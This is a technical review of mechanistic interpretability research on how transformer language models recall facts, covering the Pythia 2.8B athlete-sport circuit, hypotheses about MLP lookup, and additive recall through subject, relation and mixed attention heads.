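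Nichani and colleagues also show that a one-layer transformer can answer every question in an artificial recall task by storing the facts either in its attention heads or in its MLP layer, so the architecture alone doesn't determine where a model stores facts.

### Can a head work by translation alone?

*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2026) proves that heads can also extract a subject's attributes without storing any facts themselves. In its construction, the subject's embedding consists of separate blocks, one for each relation. The embedding of "France" would have one block that encodes "Paris" and another that encodes "French". Each relation has one head, which reads only that relation's block. With $N$ subjects, each head needs an internal size of $6 \log N$. For 4,096 subjects that is between 50 and 72, depending on the base of the logarithm,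 so a head about the size of those in GPT-2 XL would be enough.

A head of this kind should also work for a new subject if the subject's embedding has the same format. Ravfogel and colleagues tested a similar prediction in trained one-layer models. They froze the model, gave every subject new random answers, and rebuilt only the subjects' embeddings to encode those answers. The models then recalled many of the new facts without further training. This is good evidence for translation in these models, and it shows that training can produce a general selector. But the MLP layer did the selecting and the attention weights were uniform, so the result doesn't show that attention heads in large models are selectors.

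The researchers trained linear probes on five large models, with 0.5 to about 15 billion parameters, to predict the attribute's unembedding vector from the last subject token. On facts that the models knew from a public benchmark, the probes ranked the right token first in 53% to 55% of cases, compared with 14% to 18% for always choosing the most common answer. The results were best about three quarters of the way through the models.

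The attribute is therefore often available at the subject in a form that a linear map, such as an OV matrix, can translate. But the probes had a rank of 512, while a head in Llama-3.1 8B, one of the models tested, has a rank of at most 128, so a head may not be able to do everything the probes can. The researchers also point out that their evidence for large models is only correlational.

### Evidence from real heads

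The token-to-token matrix seems to favour storage, because it links "France" to "Paris" without using the enriched vector from the middle layers. However, in every model except Llama-3.1 70B, Elhelo and Geva passed the embeddings through the model's first MLP layer before applying the OV matrix. *Improving Transformers with Dynamically Composable Multi-Head Attention* (2024) uses the same step and reports better results than with plain embeddings. The extra step makes the input more realistic, but the first MLP layer may already have added information about Paris.

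In Llama-3.1 70B, 26 heads pass the threshold for capitals with plain embeddings, so these links don't depend on anything an MLP layer adds. But the embeddings may already contain attributes. Ravfogel and colleagues' probes recovered some attributes of people from the input embeddings, though less reliably than from later layers. A head could therefore extract "Paris" from the embedding of "France" without storing the link itself.

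The experiments on enrichment point more towards translation. When Geva and colleagues gave the attention heads in GPT-2 early vectors for the subject, the rate of extraction events fell by up to half. Heads that stored complete links from names to attributes should depend less on what the middle layers add. But an early vector may fail to identify the subject, particularly when the name has several tokens. Extraction also didn't stop completely, so some links may need little enrichment.

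The token-to-token matrix has no row for a name of several tokens, such as "Beats Music". The rows for "Beats" and "Music" needn't have a high score for "Apple", since neither word identifies the company. Elhelo and Geva therefore tested whether scores calculated from single-token names also predict what heads write for longer names, using 11 relations in GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models. In 53 of 64 comparisons, the correlation was higher for longer names or at most 0.05 lower, and the largest drop was 0.13. For capitals in Pythia 12B with normal attention, the correlation was 0.87 for longer names and 0.85 for single tokens.

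This suggests that the model represents "France" and a country with a longer name in a similar format by the time these heads read them. A head that translates this format would work for both. A head that stores links could also handle both, but it would need a separate link for each country. The result is modest evidence for translation, at least for countries. The test included only 30 to 34 countries with longer names when it measured capitals and 70 when it measured languages, and it included no facts about companies or individual people.

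A more direct test would separate the country's identity from its capital. Researchers could take the vector at "France", replace the part that encodes "Paris" with the part that encodes "Rome", and give the changed vector only to the heads that score high for capitals. If the heads wrote "Rome", they would be converting information that earlier layers had already retrieved, whereas if they still wrote "Paris", their own weights would contain the link between France and Paris. Ravfogel and colleagues made this kind of swap in their one-layer models, and the output changed to match the new attribute. In a large model, it may be hard to change the capital without also changing what identifies the country.

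Capitals are also a limited test because there are so few of them. A head could store a few dozen links between countries and capitals, or translate every country to its capital in the same way, and the results would look similar. Athletes and their sports offer many more subjects and only a few possible answers. In Pythia 2.8B, head 20 in layer 16 alone carries much of the information about the sport to the final token.

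## Athletes and their sports in Pythia 2.8B

Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) identified this head, which they called L16H20, in a series of posts titled *Fact Finding*. They mainly wanted to explain, neuron by neuron, how a model's MLP layers look up a fact. To do that, they first needed the circuit for one narrow task, meaning the components and connections that are enough to perform it.

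The researchers chose the sports of athletes because one part of a name usually isn't enough to identify the sport. Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan both played basketball, but we can't infer from this which sport a Michael Duncan would play. The model therefore has to combine the parts of the name before it can recall the sport. The researchers also expected *superposition*, in which a model represents more features than it has neurons by spreading each one over many neurons.

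### The athletes and the prompt

The Google DeepMind team took several thousand athletes from Wikidata and kept 1,500 who play baseball, basketball or American football. Pythia 2.8B, which has 32 layers, was the smallest model that could name the sport for many of them. Each prompt began with "Fact: Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf" and continued with, for example, "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". The golf example improved the model's performance, probably by raising the logits of all sports. Without it, the model often put weight on "his" or "her". Golf was neutral because it is not one of the three possible answers.

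The researchers included only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. They warn that such a filter can select lucky guesses. If the model had no information about 1,000 athletes and picked one of the three sports at random for each, about 333 answers would be right. The 50% threshold removes low-confidence guesses, but not confident guesses based on how a name sounds, like the shortcuts that Saynova and colleagues found in GPT-2.

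The filter also makes the model's own accuracy on these athletes 100%. The accuracies of the simplified versions below therefore measure how much of the model's correct behaviour each version reproduces, rather than how accurately Pythia recalls athletes' sports in general.

### L16H20 and the heads that depend on it

The researchers used path patching to find the components that affect the answer directly. For each head and MLP layer at the final token, they replaced the output with the one from a prompt about an athlete who plays another sport. For example, if the original prompt was about Tim Duncan and the replacement came from a prompt about the baseball player George Brett, they measured how far the logit for "basketball" fell relative to the logit for "baseball".

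Only a few components had much effect, the most important being L16H20, followed by L21H9. auto_circuit's *Sports players official*, a version of the circuit written as code, lists four more heads: L17H30, L19H24, L22H15 and L22H17. Of these, L19H24 matters consistently only for baseball players, and L22H17 only for basketball players and some baseball players.

From the final token, the six heads attend mostly to the last token of the athlete's name. Otherwise, they usually attend to the marker that opens the text or to the line break after the golf example, which seem to be resting positions. A few also give some attention to "plays" and "sport". Since the heads affect the logits directly and read mainly from the last token of the name, the athlete's sport must already be available there.

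To find out what the heads read at the name, the Google DeepMind researchers patched each component that writes to the last subject token, but only along the route through one head's OV matrix to the logits. For the five heads after L16H20, much of the effect came from something L16H20 had written at the name. L16H20 therefore does two jobs:

- At the final token, it reads the last subject token and raises the logit of the correct sport.
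- At the last subject token, it attends to that same position and writes the sport there again. The five heads in later layers read this output and carry it to the final token.

The second job makes subject enrichment and attribute extraction harder to separate, because an extraction head is also adding information to the subject. A knockout that blocks L16H20's attention from the final token to the name would remove the head's direct contribution, but later heads could still move what it had written at the name to the final token.

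L16H20 depends mostly on earlier MLP layers at the last subject token, particularly layers 8, 11 and 13. The researchers think these layers strengthen a signal that is already present rather than recall the sport, and their classifier, built from the head's weights, supports this view.

### A classifier built from the head's weights

A linear probe normally needs training. The Google DeepMind researchers instead made one by multiplying L16H20's OV matrix by the unembedding columns for the three sports:

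$$z = (x_{\text{name}} - \bar{x}) \; W_{OV}^{16,20} \; W_U[:,\{\text{baseball},\,\text{basketball},\,\text{football}\}]$$

Here $x_{\text{name}}$ is the vector at the last subject token as it enters layer 16, and $\bar{x}$ is the average of that vector over the athletes. The largest of the three numbers in $z$ gives the predicted sport. This classifier replaces everything the model does from layer 16 onwards, and it was right for 98% of the athletes.

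Part of the missing 2% arises because, for some athletes, L16H20 attends to an earlier token of the name, such as the second-last, instead of the last. The researchers suggest that the first four tokens of a five-token name may already identify the person, so the model looks up the sport at the fourth token.

Such a classifier is hard to overfit because only the averages come from the data, and its meaning is clear from the circuit. The risk returns if a researcher builds a classifier from every head and keeps the most accurate, so the team first narrowed the choice of heads with path patching. The 98% accuracy covers only the choice between three sports. It doesn't show why the model names a sport at all, or how confident the model is. The researchers chose to measure accuracy rather than confidence because they expected the later heads mainly to amplify L16H20's signal.

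The experiments on capitals left open whether heads store facts or translate them. For athletes' sports, the evidence favours translation. The researchers trained an ordinary logistic regression on the same position and found that by layer 6 it predicted the sport well for athletes outside its training set. A classifier that had only memorised links between individual athletes and sports could not do this, so the vectors at the names of different basketball players must have something in common that indicates the sport. A head can read this with only a few directions, which L16H20's weights seem to provide.

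### From name tokens to a readable sport

The classifier also works on vectors from earlier layers, if the average comes from the same layer. Accuracy was about 90% after layer 6 and levelled off around layer 8. The sport is therefore readable many layers before L16H20 reads it. Hochman and colleagues later found something similar in Llama 3.1 8B.

The golf example comes before the name, so it could prompt the model to look up a sport. When the Google DeepMind researchers tested this by running the model on just the opening marker and the athlete's name, accuracy dropped only a little. The model seems to look up the sport whenever it processes the name, which fits the idea that enrichment prepares a subject for any question that may follow.

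They then replaced the output of all attention layers from layer 2 upwards with averages, which also had only a slight effect. Doing the same to layer 0 or layer 1 had a severe effect. Those two layers combine the parts of the name at the last subject token, and the MLP layers after them do most of the lookup without further input from attention. The table shows the accuracy of the weight-based classifier as the researchers removed more of the model.

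| What remains of the model | Sport read after layer 6 | Sport read after layer 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to that layer | about 90% | 98% |
| Name only, no attention from layer 2 upwards | 85% | 94% |
| The same, with MLP layer 1 also averaged out | 81% | 90% |

For athletes with one token for each name, the first two layers can be simplified further. Pythia computes each layer's attention and MLP outputs in parallel, so MLP layer 0 receives only the token's embedding and acts as a second embedding table. If the attention weights are also fixed at their averages, the vector that enters layer 2 is a plain sum:

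$$x = \underbrace{e_{\text{last}} + m_{\text{last}}}_{\text{last name}} \; + \; \underbrace{e_{\text{first}} A_0 + (e_{\text{first}} + m_{\text{first}}) A_1}_{\text{first name}} \; + \; b$$

Here $e$ is a token's embedding and $m$ is what MLP layer 0 adds for it. $A_0$ and $A_1$ combine the OV matrices of the heads in layers 0 and 1, weighted by each head's average attention to the first name, and $b$ is a constant from the opening marker. Holding the attention weights constant reduced accuracy only slightly beyond the loss from removing MLP layer 1.

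The remaining model is a stack of five MLP layers, 2 to 6, which takes the sum of two name tokens and returns a sport. Google DeepMind reports 86% accuracy for this reduced model on a filtered set of two-token names, so the figure isn't directly comparable with the 81% in the table. It is more useful to compare it with a logistic regression on the summed name tokens before any of the five layers, which reached about 50%, where guessing would give 33%. The name tokens alone therefore predict the sport better than chance, but the MLP layers raise accuracy much further.

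The researchers chose layer 6 as the cut-off partly for convenience. They say they could have stopped almost anywhere between layers 4 and 15, since accuracy rises gradually. The version coded in auto_circuit includes MLP layers up to 15, with the exact set of connections described as "somewhat ambiguous". A simplified circuit's accuracy can also depend on how researchers remove the rest of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) discusses this problem and uses this circuit as one of its test cases.

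### Can single neurons recognise an athlete?

The researchers now had about 50,000 neurons that could recall a sport, and they tried to work out how. A single neuron can recognise one name by responding only when both parts are present:

$$\text{ReLU}(\text{is\_Michael} + \text{is\_Jordan} - 1)$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so the result is 1 for Michael Jordan and 0 for Michael Smith or Keith Jordan. One neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret, but would use up neurons quickly. Google DeepMind therefore tested *single-step detokenization*, a version with superposition in which each neuron responds to several athletes and each athlete activates many neurons. A neuron for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would also respond to the invented name Tim Jordan, but such errors would differ between neurons and largely cancel out.

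If this hypothesis were right, each neuron would read the name tokens directly, and the five MLP layers could work independently. The researchers tested this by averaging out the connection between each pair of MLP layers while leaving both layers' connections to the extraction heads intact. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections that started at layer 2. This doesn't completely rule out the hypothesis, because layer 2 might only rescale the name tokens in a fixed way that later layers rely on.

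The hypothesis also implies that the same neurons matter for every fact the model can recall about a person. The researchers found nine facts that Pythia could recall about Michael Jordan, then removed one neuron at a time and compared the effects on the nine answers. The correlations were very low, except for a moderate one between the year of his NBA draft and the year he played in the Olympics, perhaps because both answers are years. The test covers just one athlete, but its results are hard to reconcile with neurons that recall all of a person's facts at once.

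A third test asked whether the neurons that L16H20 reads combine the two names themselves. For a neuron's average activation $\bar{n}$, the researchers calculated a *non-linear excess*:

$$\bar{n}(\text{Michael Jordan}) - \bar{n}(\text{Michael, other surname}) - \bar{n}(\text{other first name, Jordan}) + \bar{n}(\text{both names different})$$

A neuron that activates only when both names are present gives $1 - 0 - 0 + 0 = 1$, while one that just adds a response to "Michael" and a response to "Jordan" gives 0. The averages came from about 10,000 combinations of real athletes' first and last names. The researchers compared the excess before and after each neuron's nonlinear function to tell whether the neuron combined the names itself or received the combination from earlier neurons. They then weighted each neuron by its direct effect through L16H20.

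Combination within these neurons accounted for a median of about 23% of the total effect. Most of the combining of names had apparently happened earlier. The researchers don't want to rely heavily on this number, because it is a difference of differences and involved many subjective choices. But together with the other two tests, it makes a single-step explanation very unlikely.

### Hash and lookup

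Under the second hypothesis, early layers first turn each full name into a *hash*, a vector nearly perpendicular to the vectors of all other names, including names that share a part with it. Later layers then map these hashes to sports. Hashing would keep the later layers from confusing people who share a name, such as Michael Jordan and Michael Smith. Their representations start out similar because the input is a sum of two names, but a shared first name is almost no evidence of a shared sport. In its strict form, the hypothesis assumes that the early layers store no information about actual athletes.

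Two of Google DeepMind's tests contradict the strict form, in which the early layers only hash names. Probe accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the layers, with a marked increase between layers 4 and 5, whereas pure hashing should have kept it at chance in the early layers and then made it jump. Early MLP layers also had larger outputs for known names than for unknown combinations of the same first and last names, so they carry some information about which people exist. *Localising recognition* searches for a small set of neurons that distinguish known from unknown entities, then uses them to extract a list of entities the model knows.

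The remaining test supports a weaker form of the hypothesis. If an MLP layer treated the two names separately, its outputs would satisfy

$$f(\text{Michael Jordan}) + f(\text{Tim Duncan}) = f(\text{Michael Duncan}) + f(\text{Tim Jordan})$$

The researchers divided the difference between the two sides by the difference they got with unrelated unknown names on the right. A ratio of 0 would mean that the layer keeps the two names separate, and a ratio of 1 would mean that it treats Michael Duncan like any unknown person. Most layers broke the equality significantly but not completely. Partial hashing predicts this, but any mechanism that combines names nonlinearly would also break the equality, so the result is weak evidence for hashing in particular.

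One neuron, L5N6045 in MLP layer 5, did have a recognisable role. It activates more for baseball players than for others, with an AUROC of 0.893, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. It partly amplifies evidence for baseball that earlier layers have found. However, when the researchers removed the directions most closely tied to that evidence from its input weights, the AUROC fell only to 0.83, so the neuron seems to add something of its own. It isn't specific to baseball, since it also responds to "External" in Wikipedia's "External Links" heading.

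### What an explanation of memorisation could look like

The researchers considered the ambitious part of the project mostly a failure. They knew which layers perform the lookup and what goes in and out, but not how the neurons produce the result. In a later post in the series, Google DeepMind argues there may be little more to find.

The argument concerns *pure memorisation*, where known examples don't help with new ones. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help anyone guess Donovan Mitchell's team. Explanations of neural networks usually depend on general intermediate features, such as an edge in an image that helps to identify many objects. Pure memorisation has no such features. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for the baseball player Aaron Judge, with no general description that explains both numbers. Each neuron is a small lookup table, and the network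 adds the tables together. The only complete explanation would be the full table of athletes and their sports.

This argument is convincing for arbitrary facts, but the athlete task isn't entirely arbitrary. The researchers mention that some surnames point to a sport and that a name's cultural origin may help. They call such tasks memorisation with rules of thumb, and expect the rules, but not the exceptions, to leave features that can be found. The baseball neuron isn't a counterexample to the argument, because "plays baseball" is the answer, not a feature the model could use to work it out.

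The experiments also can't rule out further structure. The team studied 1,500 facts in 50,000 neurons that store much else, so many explanations could fit the data. They tried to avoid this problem by training small networks to memorise random labels for pairs of integers, where they controlled all the data, but these networks were no easier to interpret. They left the small-network experiments out of the published series because the results were uniformly negative, so readers can't check them.

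Nanda and colleagues recommend treating the early MLP layers as a "multi-token embedding", a table that turns a full name into a vector, as the ordinary embedding table does for a single token. Researchers could then study which attributes the vector contains and how later heads use them, without explaining how the table works inside. The lack of that explanation would not affect most work on attribute extraction.

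### Later assessments and related work

Reviewing the project about a year later, Nanda called the results fairly negative and said they had helped turn him away from trying to reverse-engineer models completely. He suggested alternatives such as transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate an MLP layer with units that are easier to interpret. He still rated the circuit analysis highly and counted it among the studies of factual recall he trusts most, though he admitted he is biased. But he had seen little work that built on it. Researchers have since used the same athletes in experiments on editing facts.

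Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) describes a small follow-up on an 18-layer model, which Anthropic asks readers to treat as preliminary. A sparse autoencoder at layer 9 found features for basketball, baseball and tennis at the athletes' names. Many heads turned these features into words for the right sport, and the top five were in layers 11, 13 and 14. The same heads worked for all three sports. These results support the idea that heads translate a sport already present at the name, but suggest L16H20's dominant role may be specific to Pythia.

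The same follow-up shows that the model can sometimes predict an athlete's sport without the real surname. "Serena" may be enough to suggest tennis, for example, but the model can't get from "Michael" to basketball without "Jordan". When Anthropic's researchers replaced the surnames of a handful of athletes with "Smith", the model still predicted the original sport for some of them. Its predictions got worse for exactly those athletes for whom a feature that responds to the ends of names had contributed strongly to the original answer.

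More recently, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do, and they use neurons to trace circuits. This could make it easier to list the neurons that matter for one athlete, but it wouldn't by itself explain how the same neurons work for hundreds of others. Beckmann argues that the basic idea of recall by MLP layers holds despite superposition, because a feature spread over many neurons still has a definite effect when it passes through a weight matrix. That is compatible with the Pythia results, where the lookup clearly happens but is hard to describe in terms of single neurons.

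The one-layer models of Ravfogel and colleagues avoid the problem because each subject has its own embedding. When these embeddings were trainable, a linear map for each relation could read the attributes from them almost perfectly. Because "Michael" and "Jordan" also appear in other people's names, Pythia can't store Michael Jordan's sport in the same way and has to build a vector for the person first.

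The Pythia experiments are also limited because every prompt asks for a sport, so they don't show how the model would choose between an athlete's sport, team and birthplace. Nanda and colleagues cite evidence from *Summing Up the Facts*, then unpublished, that the extraction heads still attend to the athlete and write the sport even when the question is about something else. If so, other components must lead the model to the correct answer when it is not a sport.

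## Subject heads, relation heads and mixed heads: recall as a sum

When the prompt is "Fact: Michael Jordan is from the country of", a sport head in Pythia 2.8B still raises the logit of "basketball". In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda explain how the model can name a country anyway. Some heads at the final token read the name and raise the logits of words that the model links to Jordan, including "basketball" and "USA". Other heads, together with the MLP layers, respond to "is from the country of" and raise the logits of many countries. Both groups raise "USA", but only one raises "basketball" and only the other raises "France", so "USA" can end up with the highest total.

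Every transformer's logits are a sum of its components' contributions, so calling recall additive has to mean more than that. The researchers call recall additive if several components independently raise the correct answer, differ in which other words they raise, and reinforce each other on the correct answer. It doesn't matter whether any of them would rank that answer first on its own.

### Splitting a head's contribution by source token

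Direct logit attribution gives one number for a head's effect on a token's logit. This number can hide two sources, because a head may attend to an athlete's name and to the word "sport" at the same time. Chughtai and colleagues therefore split it by position. Leaving out layer normalisation, head $h$ adds

$$D_{h,i}(t) = \alpha^{h}_{N,i} \; x_i \, W_{OV}^{h} \, W_U[:,t]$$

to the logit of token $t$ by attending from the final token $N$ to position $i$. Adding this up over the subject's tokens gives $D^{\text{subj}}_h$, and adding it up over the relation's tokens gives $D^{\text{rel}}_h$. To classify a head for one relation, the researchers averaged both over all prompts with that relation, using the correct answer $a$ as the token, and took the ratio:

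$$\rho_h = \frac{\text{mean of } D^{\text{subj}}_h(a)}{\text{mean of } D^{\text{rel}}_h(a)}$$

A head with a ratio above 10 is a *subject head*, one with a ratio below 1/10 is a *relation head*, and an important head with a ratio in between is a *mixed head*. For example, a head that adds 1.2 logits from the name and 0.1 from the relation's words has a ratio of 12, so it is a subject head. If it added 0.8 from the name, its ratio would be 8 and it would be a mixed head, although most of its contribution would still come from the name. The researchers acknowledge that the boundaries are somewhat arbitrary. A head's type also depends on the relation, so a subject head for one question may be a mixed head for another.

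The information a head reads from one position may have originated at another, which matters for larger models. The word "sport" comes after "Michael Jordan", so an earlier head may already have copied information about Jordan to the "sport" position. Popovič and Färber later used the same split to trace the decisions of their relation probes to individual tokens.

### What each contributor adds

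L16H20, which carries much of the athlete's sport to the final token, is a subject head for sports, as are L21H9 and L22H17. To see what these heads extract from a name, Chughtai and colleagues set each head's attention to the last subject token to 1 and checked which words it promoted. L21H9 promoted "tennis" for Roger Federer and "soccer" for David Beckham, but no sport for Stephen Hawking. Many heads extract more than one kind of fact. L17H2, a subject head for countries, also extracts cities, and L18H14, a subject head for universities, promotes "Cambridge" for Hawking but "Chicago" for Michael Jordan. When the researchers ran 10,000 CounterFact prompts, the words L21H9 promoted most strongly included "beer", "coffee" and "gun" as well as sports, so the label "sport head" describes only what it does with athletes.

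Relation heads raise members of the requested category without favouring the correct one. For the country of the Eiffel Tower, the strongest relation head put "territory" and "countries" first and ranked "England" and "Netherlands" above "France". L13H31 is a relation head for both sports and countries. To test whether relation heads depend on the subject, the researchers replaced the outputs of the top five with their outputs from a prompt about another subject. For sports, this didn't reduce performance on average. For countries, the correct answer's lead over the other subject's answer fell slightly.

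Mixed heads do both jobs. L22H15 is a mixed head for sports, and on the question about Michael Jordan's sport it made the following contributions:

| Word | From the name | From the relation's words | Head's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | 0.397 | 1.026 | 1.427 |
| games | below 0.33 | 1.082 | 1.354 |

The relation's words raise "games" slightly more than "basketball", but adding the subject's name puts "basketball" ahead. L23H22, a mixed head for countries, gets more from the subject than from the relation. For the Colosseum, it adds 0.960 to "Italy" from the name and 0.304 from the relation's words.

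The MLP layers at the final token act much like relation heads, but cover a wider range of words. In their summed output for the country of the Eiffel Tower, "Niger" ranks first, followed by "Burk", the start of "Burkina Faso", and "France" isn't in the top fifty. For the capital of England, "Budapest" and "Oslo" come first, and "London" isn't in the top fifty. In GPT-2 Medium, by contrast, Merullo and colleagues found an MLP layer that changes the prediction from a country to its capital. A single layer in Pythia could still do this, since summing over all layers might hide it. For some relations, the MLP layers' indirect effects do depend on the subject, which Chughtai and colleagues leave unexplained.

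Across the whole dataset, subject heads contributed 18% of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24%, mixed heads 27% and MLP layers 30%. These percentages exclude several components that lower the correct answer's logit.

### An invented sum

The numbers in this table are invented. They show how much each contributor might add to the scores of five possible next words after "Michael Jordan is from the country of".

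| Contributor | USA | basketball | Chicago | France | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2.0 | **3.0** | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | **2.5** | 1.0 |
| Mixed heads | 1.5 | 0.5 | **2.0** | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| MLP layers | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 | **2.5** |
| Total | **7.0** | 3.5 | 3.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |

No contributor ranks "USA" first, but the total puts it 2.5 logits ahead of "France", which makes it about 12 times as likely. The relation heads and MLP layers alone would leave the three countries tied at 3.5 and add nothing to "basketball", while the subject heads alone would make the model answer "basketball". For a question about Jordan's sport, the subject heads could produce the same output, as long as the other contributors raised sports instead of countries.

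Chughtai and colleagues compare this with testing whether a number is divisible by 6. One circuit adds 1 if the number is divisible by 2, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive total, and neither circuit uses the other's output. They speculate that several short circuits are easier for models to learn than one circuit with more steps. Raising the scores of some wrong answers does little harm, because the softmax gives those answers low probabilities once the correct answer is far enough ahead.

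### Selection or addition

In the three-stage account, the relation reaches the final token first and determines which attribute the heads extract. The difference between this and addition is easier to see in a simplified formula. For a given subject, let $s_h(t)$ be what head $h$ would add to word $t$ if it put all its attention on the last subject token, let $\alpha_h(r)$ be its actual attention to that token when the question is about relation $r$, and let $g_r(t)$ be everything that comes from the relation's words and the MLP layers. Then

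$$\text{logit}(t) \approx \sum_h \alpha_h(r) \, s_h(t) + g_r(t)$$

If recall worked purely by selection, changes in $\alpha_h(r)$ would be enough to pick out the answer. Heads that write sports would stop attending to Michael Jordan when the question is about his country, and $g_r$ wouldn't need to favour countries. With pure addition, $\alpha_h(r)$ would be the same for every question and only $g_r$ would change.

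The two accounts therefore disagree about what happens to "basketball" when the question is about a country. Chughtai and colleagues found that a subject head still raises it significantly, as addition predicts. They also found wrong answers of both kinds near the top of the model's final ranking. When asked for the Colosseum's country, the model ranked "Italy" first, "Albania" second and "Rome" third. "Rome" is weaker evidence than "Albania" because it is closely linked to Italy as well as to the Colosseum.

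However, how much a head attends to the subject can depend on the question. When the researchers asked different questions about Michael Jordan, L22H17 attended to his name about equally each time, but L17H2 attended more when the question was about a country or a city. Other heads varied without a clear pattern, and the handful of cases that made sense all involved countries. The researchers had hoped to find models using different combinations of heads for different relations, which would let a model extract more kinds of facts than it has heads. They concluded that the models didn't rely on the relation enough for this.

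The extraction events that Geva and colleagues counted don't settle the question, because relation heads or mixed heads in the same layer may have helped rank the answer first. Evidence for subject enrichment doesn't settle it either, because heads read from the enriched subject in both accounts.

A purely additive model would have trouble with subjects that have two attributes of the same kind. Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and died in Princeton. If subject heads raise both cities equally and relation heads raise all cities, the sum doesn't distinguish between asking where he was born and asking where he died. The model needs a component whose output depends on both Einstein and the word "born" or "died", such as a head that attends to his name for only one of the two questions. The dataset in *Summing Up the Facts* has no pairs of questions like this. The problem also doesn't arise in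 the artificial recall task of Nichani and colleagues, because no two of its relations share an answer.

Ravfogel and colleagues prove that attention can select a single attribute even in such cases. In one of their constructions, the first layer copies all the subject's attributes to the relation's position, and each later layer deletes the attributes that don't match one binary digit of the relation's number. With eight relations, three such layers reduce eight attributes to four, then two, then one. This shows that a transformer can select exactly, but not that trained language models do it this way.

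### How strong is the evidence?

Chughtai and colleagues wrote their dataset by hand. They report 106 prompts for ten relations, with six to fifteen subjects per relation, but the numbers they list for each relation add up to 93. They needed facts that the model could recall, that had one clear answer and that didn't involve copying a word from the subject. This mostly limited them to categories such as sports, countries and cities. These categories favour an additive mechanism because each has many members and a subject usually matches only one. The facts also vary in quality. One prompt is about where Charles Darwin was a professor, but he never held such a post.

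A prompt counted as correct if the answer had one of the model's ten highest logits. The answer was usually first, so this threshold probably had little effect on the averages, but it includes a few prompts where the sum didn't produce the right answer. The researchers also used GPT-4 to list the other attributes of each subject and relation, then edited the lists by hand. An attribute missing from these lists wouldn't show up in the comparisons.

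They tested whether each contributor matters by removing its direct effect on the logits, which prevents later layers from compensating. They then measured the model's loss, the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The table shows the loss before any removal and how much it rose when each contributor's direct effect was removed.

| Question | Loss before | Subject heads | Relation heads | Mixed heads | MLP layers |
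|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's sport | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
| Landmark's country | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| Country's capital | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| Athlete's league | 1.58 | +170% | +97% | +186% | +105% |
| Professor's university | 0.62 | +128% | +503% | +79% | +714% |
| Food's main nutrient | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |
| Product's company | 0.75 | +112% | +578% | +146% | +249% |
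| Person's country | 1.16 | +197% | +235% | +101% | +256% |

Some of these effects are very large. When the question was which company a product belongs to, the closest match to "Beats Music is owned by", removing the relation heads raised the loss from 0.75 to about 5.1. This corresponds to a fall in the answer's typical probability from 47% to 0.6%. But the pattern differs between relations, and removing the relation heads for nutrients or the subject heads for sports had only a small effect.

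The low figure for subject heads on sports is surprising, given how important L16H20 was in Google DeepMind's experiments. One reason is that this test covers only direct effects, so it leaves out any effect L16H20 has through later heads, which can use what it writes at the athlete's name. Two of those later heads, L17H30 and L22H15, are mixed heads here.

The choice of measure also matters. The loss depends on the correct answer's lead over every other word in the vocabulary, so it rises sharply if the model no longer favours sports over other words. Google DeepMind instead measured the difference between two sports' scores. If a relation head raises "basketball" and "baseball" equally, its contribution cancels out, which may explain why their circuit has no relation heads. Chughtai and colleagues point out that this is a general weakness of studies that compare only answers from the same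 category. The percentages in the table are therefore good evidence that the relation contributes to the answer, but they don't show which contributor distinguishes one athlete's sport from another's.

### Relation heads in larger models

The researchers found all three types of heads in GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia 6.9B, although they tested these models only briefly and only on sports and countries. But in Pythia 6.9B, the relation heads often favoured the correct answer. For example, L26H6 reads almost only from the relation's words, yet it writes "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham.

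Apparently, an earlier head copies the athlete's sport to the word "sport", and L26H6 reads it there along with many other sports. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation's words to the subject, L26H6 raised the same sports for every athlete. A head can therefore meet the definition of a relation head and still pass on a fact about the subject.

Mixed heads in Pythia 2.8B show some of the same copying. In 18 combinations of head and prompt, the researchers blocked attention from the earlier relation tokens to the subject and checked where the correct answer ranked in what the head read from the relation. The answer dropped by 167 places on average, but nearly all of this comes from one head that hardly responds to the Taj Mahal. Without that case, the average drop is 9 places. The answer ranked lower in 11 of the 18 cases, higher in three and the same in four.

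### Later tests of the additive account

*Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers* (2024) reports that, in an example about a language, removing a single head that reads the subject raised "Italian", "English" and "Spanish". This fits the additive account, since the relation's contribution should still favour languages. Removing a single relation head raised words such as "a" and "that". On the additive account, we might expect other attributes of the subject instead, but common words could also score highest if the subject's contribution is weak.

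Two other studies tracked these roles during training. *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) trained existing models on new facts and found that heads reading from the subject grew from almost none while the share of relation heads fell, mainly in the middle and deeper layers. The share of mixed heads stayed stable. *Time Course MechInterp* (2025) found that many MLP layers in a 32-layer model moved from a general role to one linked to the relation and its answers around the time accuracy passed 80%. This is compatible with MLP layers raising a whole category of answers. Both studies assign components to predefined roles, so they are weaker evidence that the roles are the right ones.

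*Promote, Suppress, Iterate* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that heads divide neatly into types. It studies questions with several answers, where the model has to recall a new answer and avoid repeating earlier ones. Most heads at the final token contributed moderately to both tasks.

Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, show that training can produce an additive mechanism in a very small model. They trained a model with one layer, three attention heads and no MLP layer on invented subjects and attributes. One head learned to read the relation and raise every attribute of the right type. Another learned to read the subject and lower every attribute that didn't belong to it. In the idealised version, the scores are:

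- Correct answer: $1 + 0 = 1$
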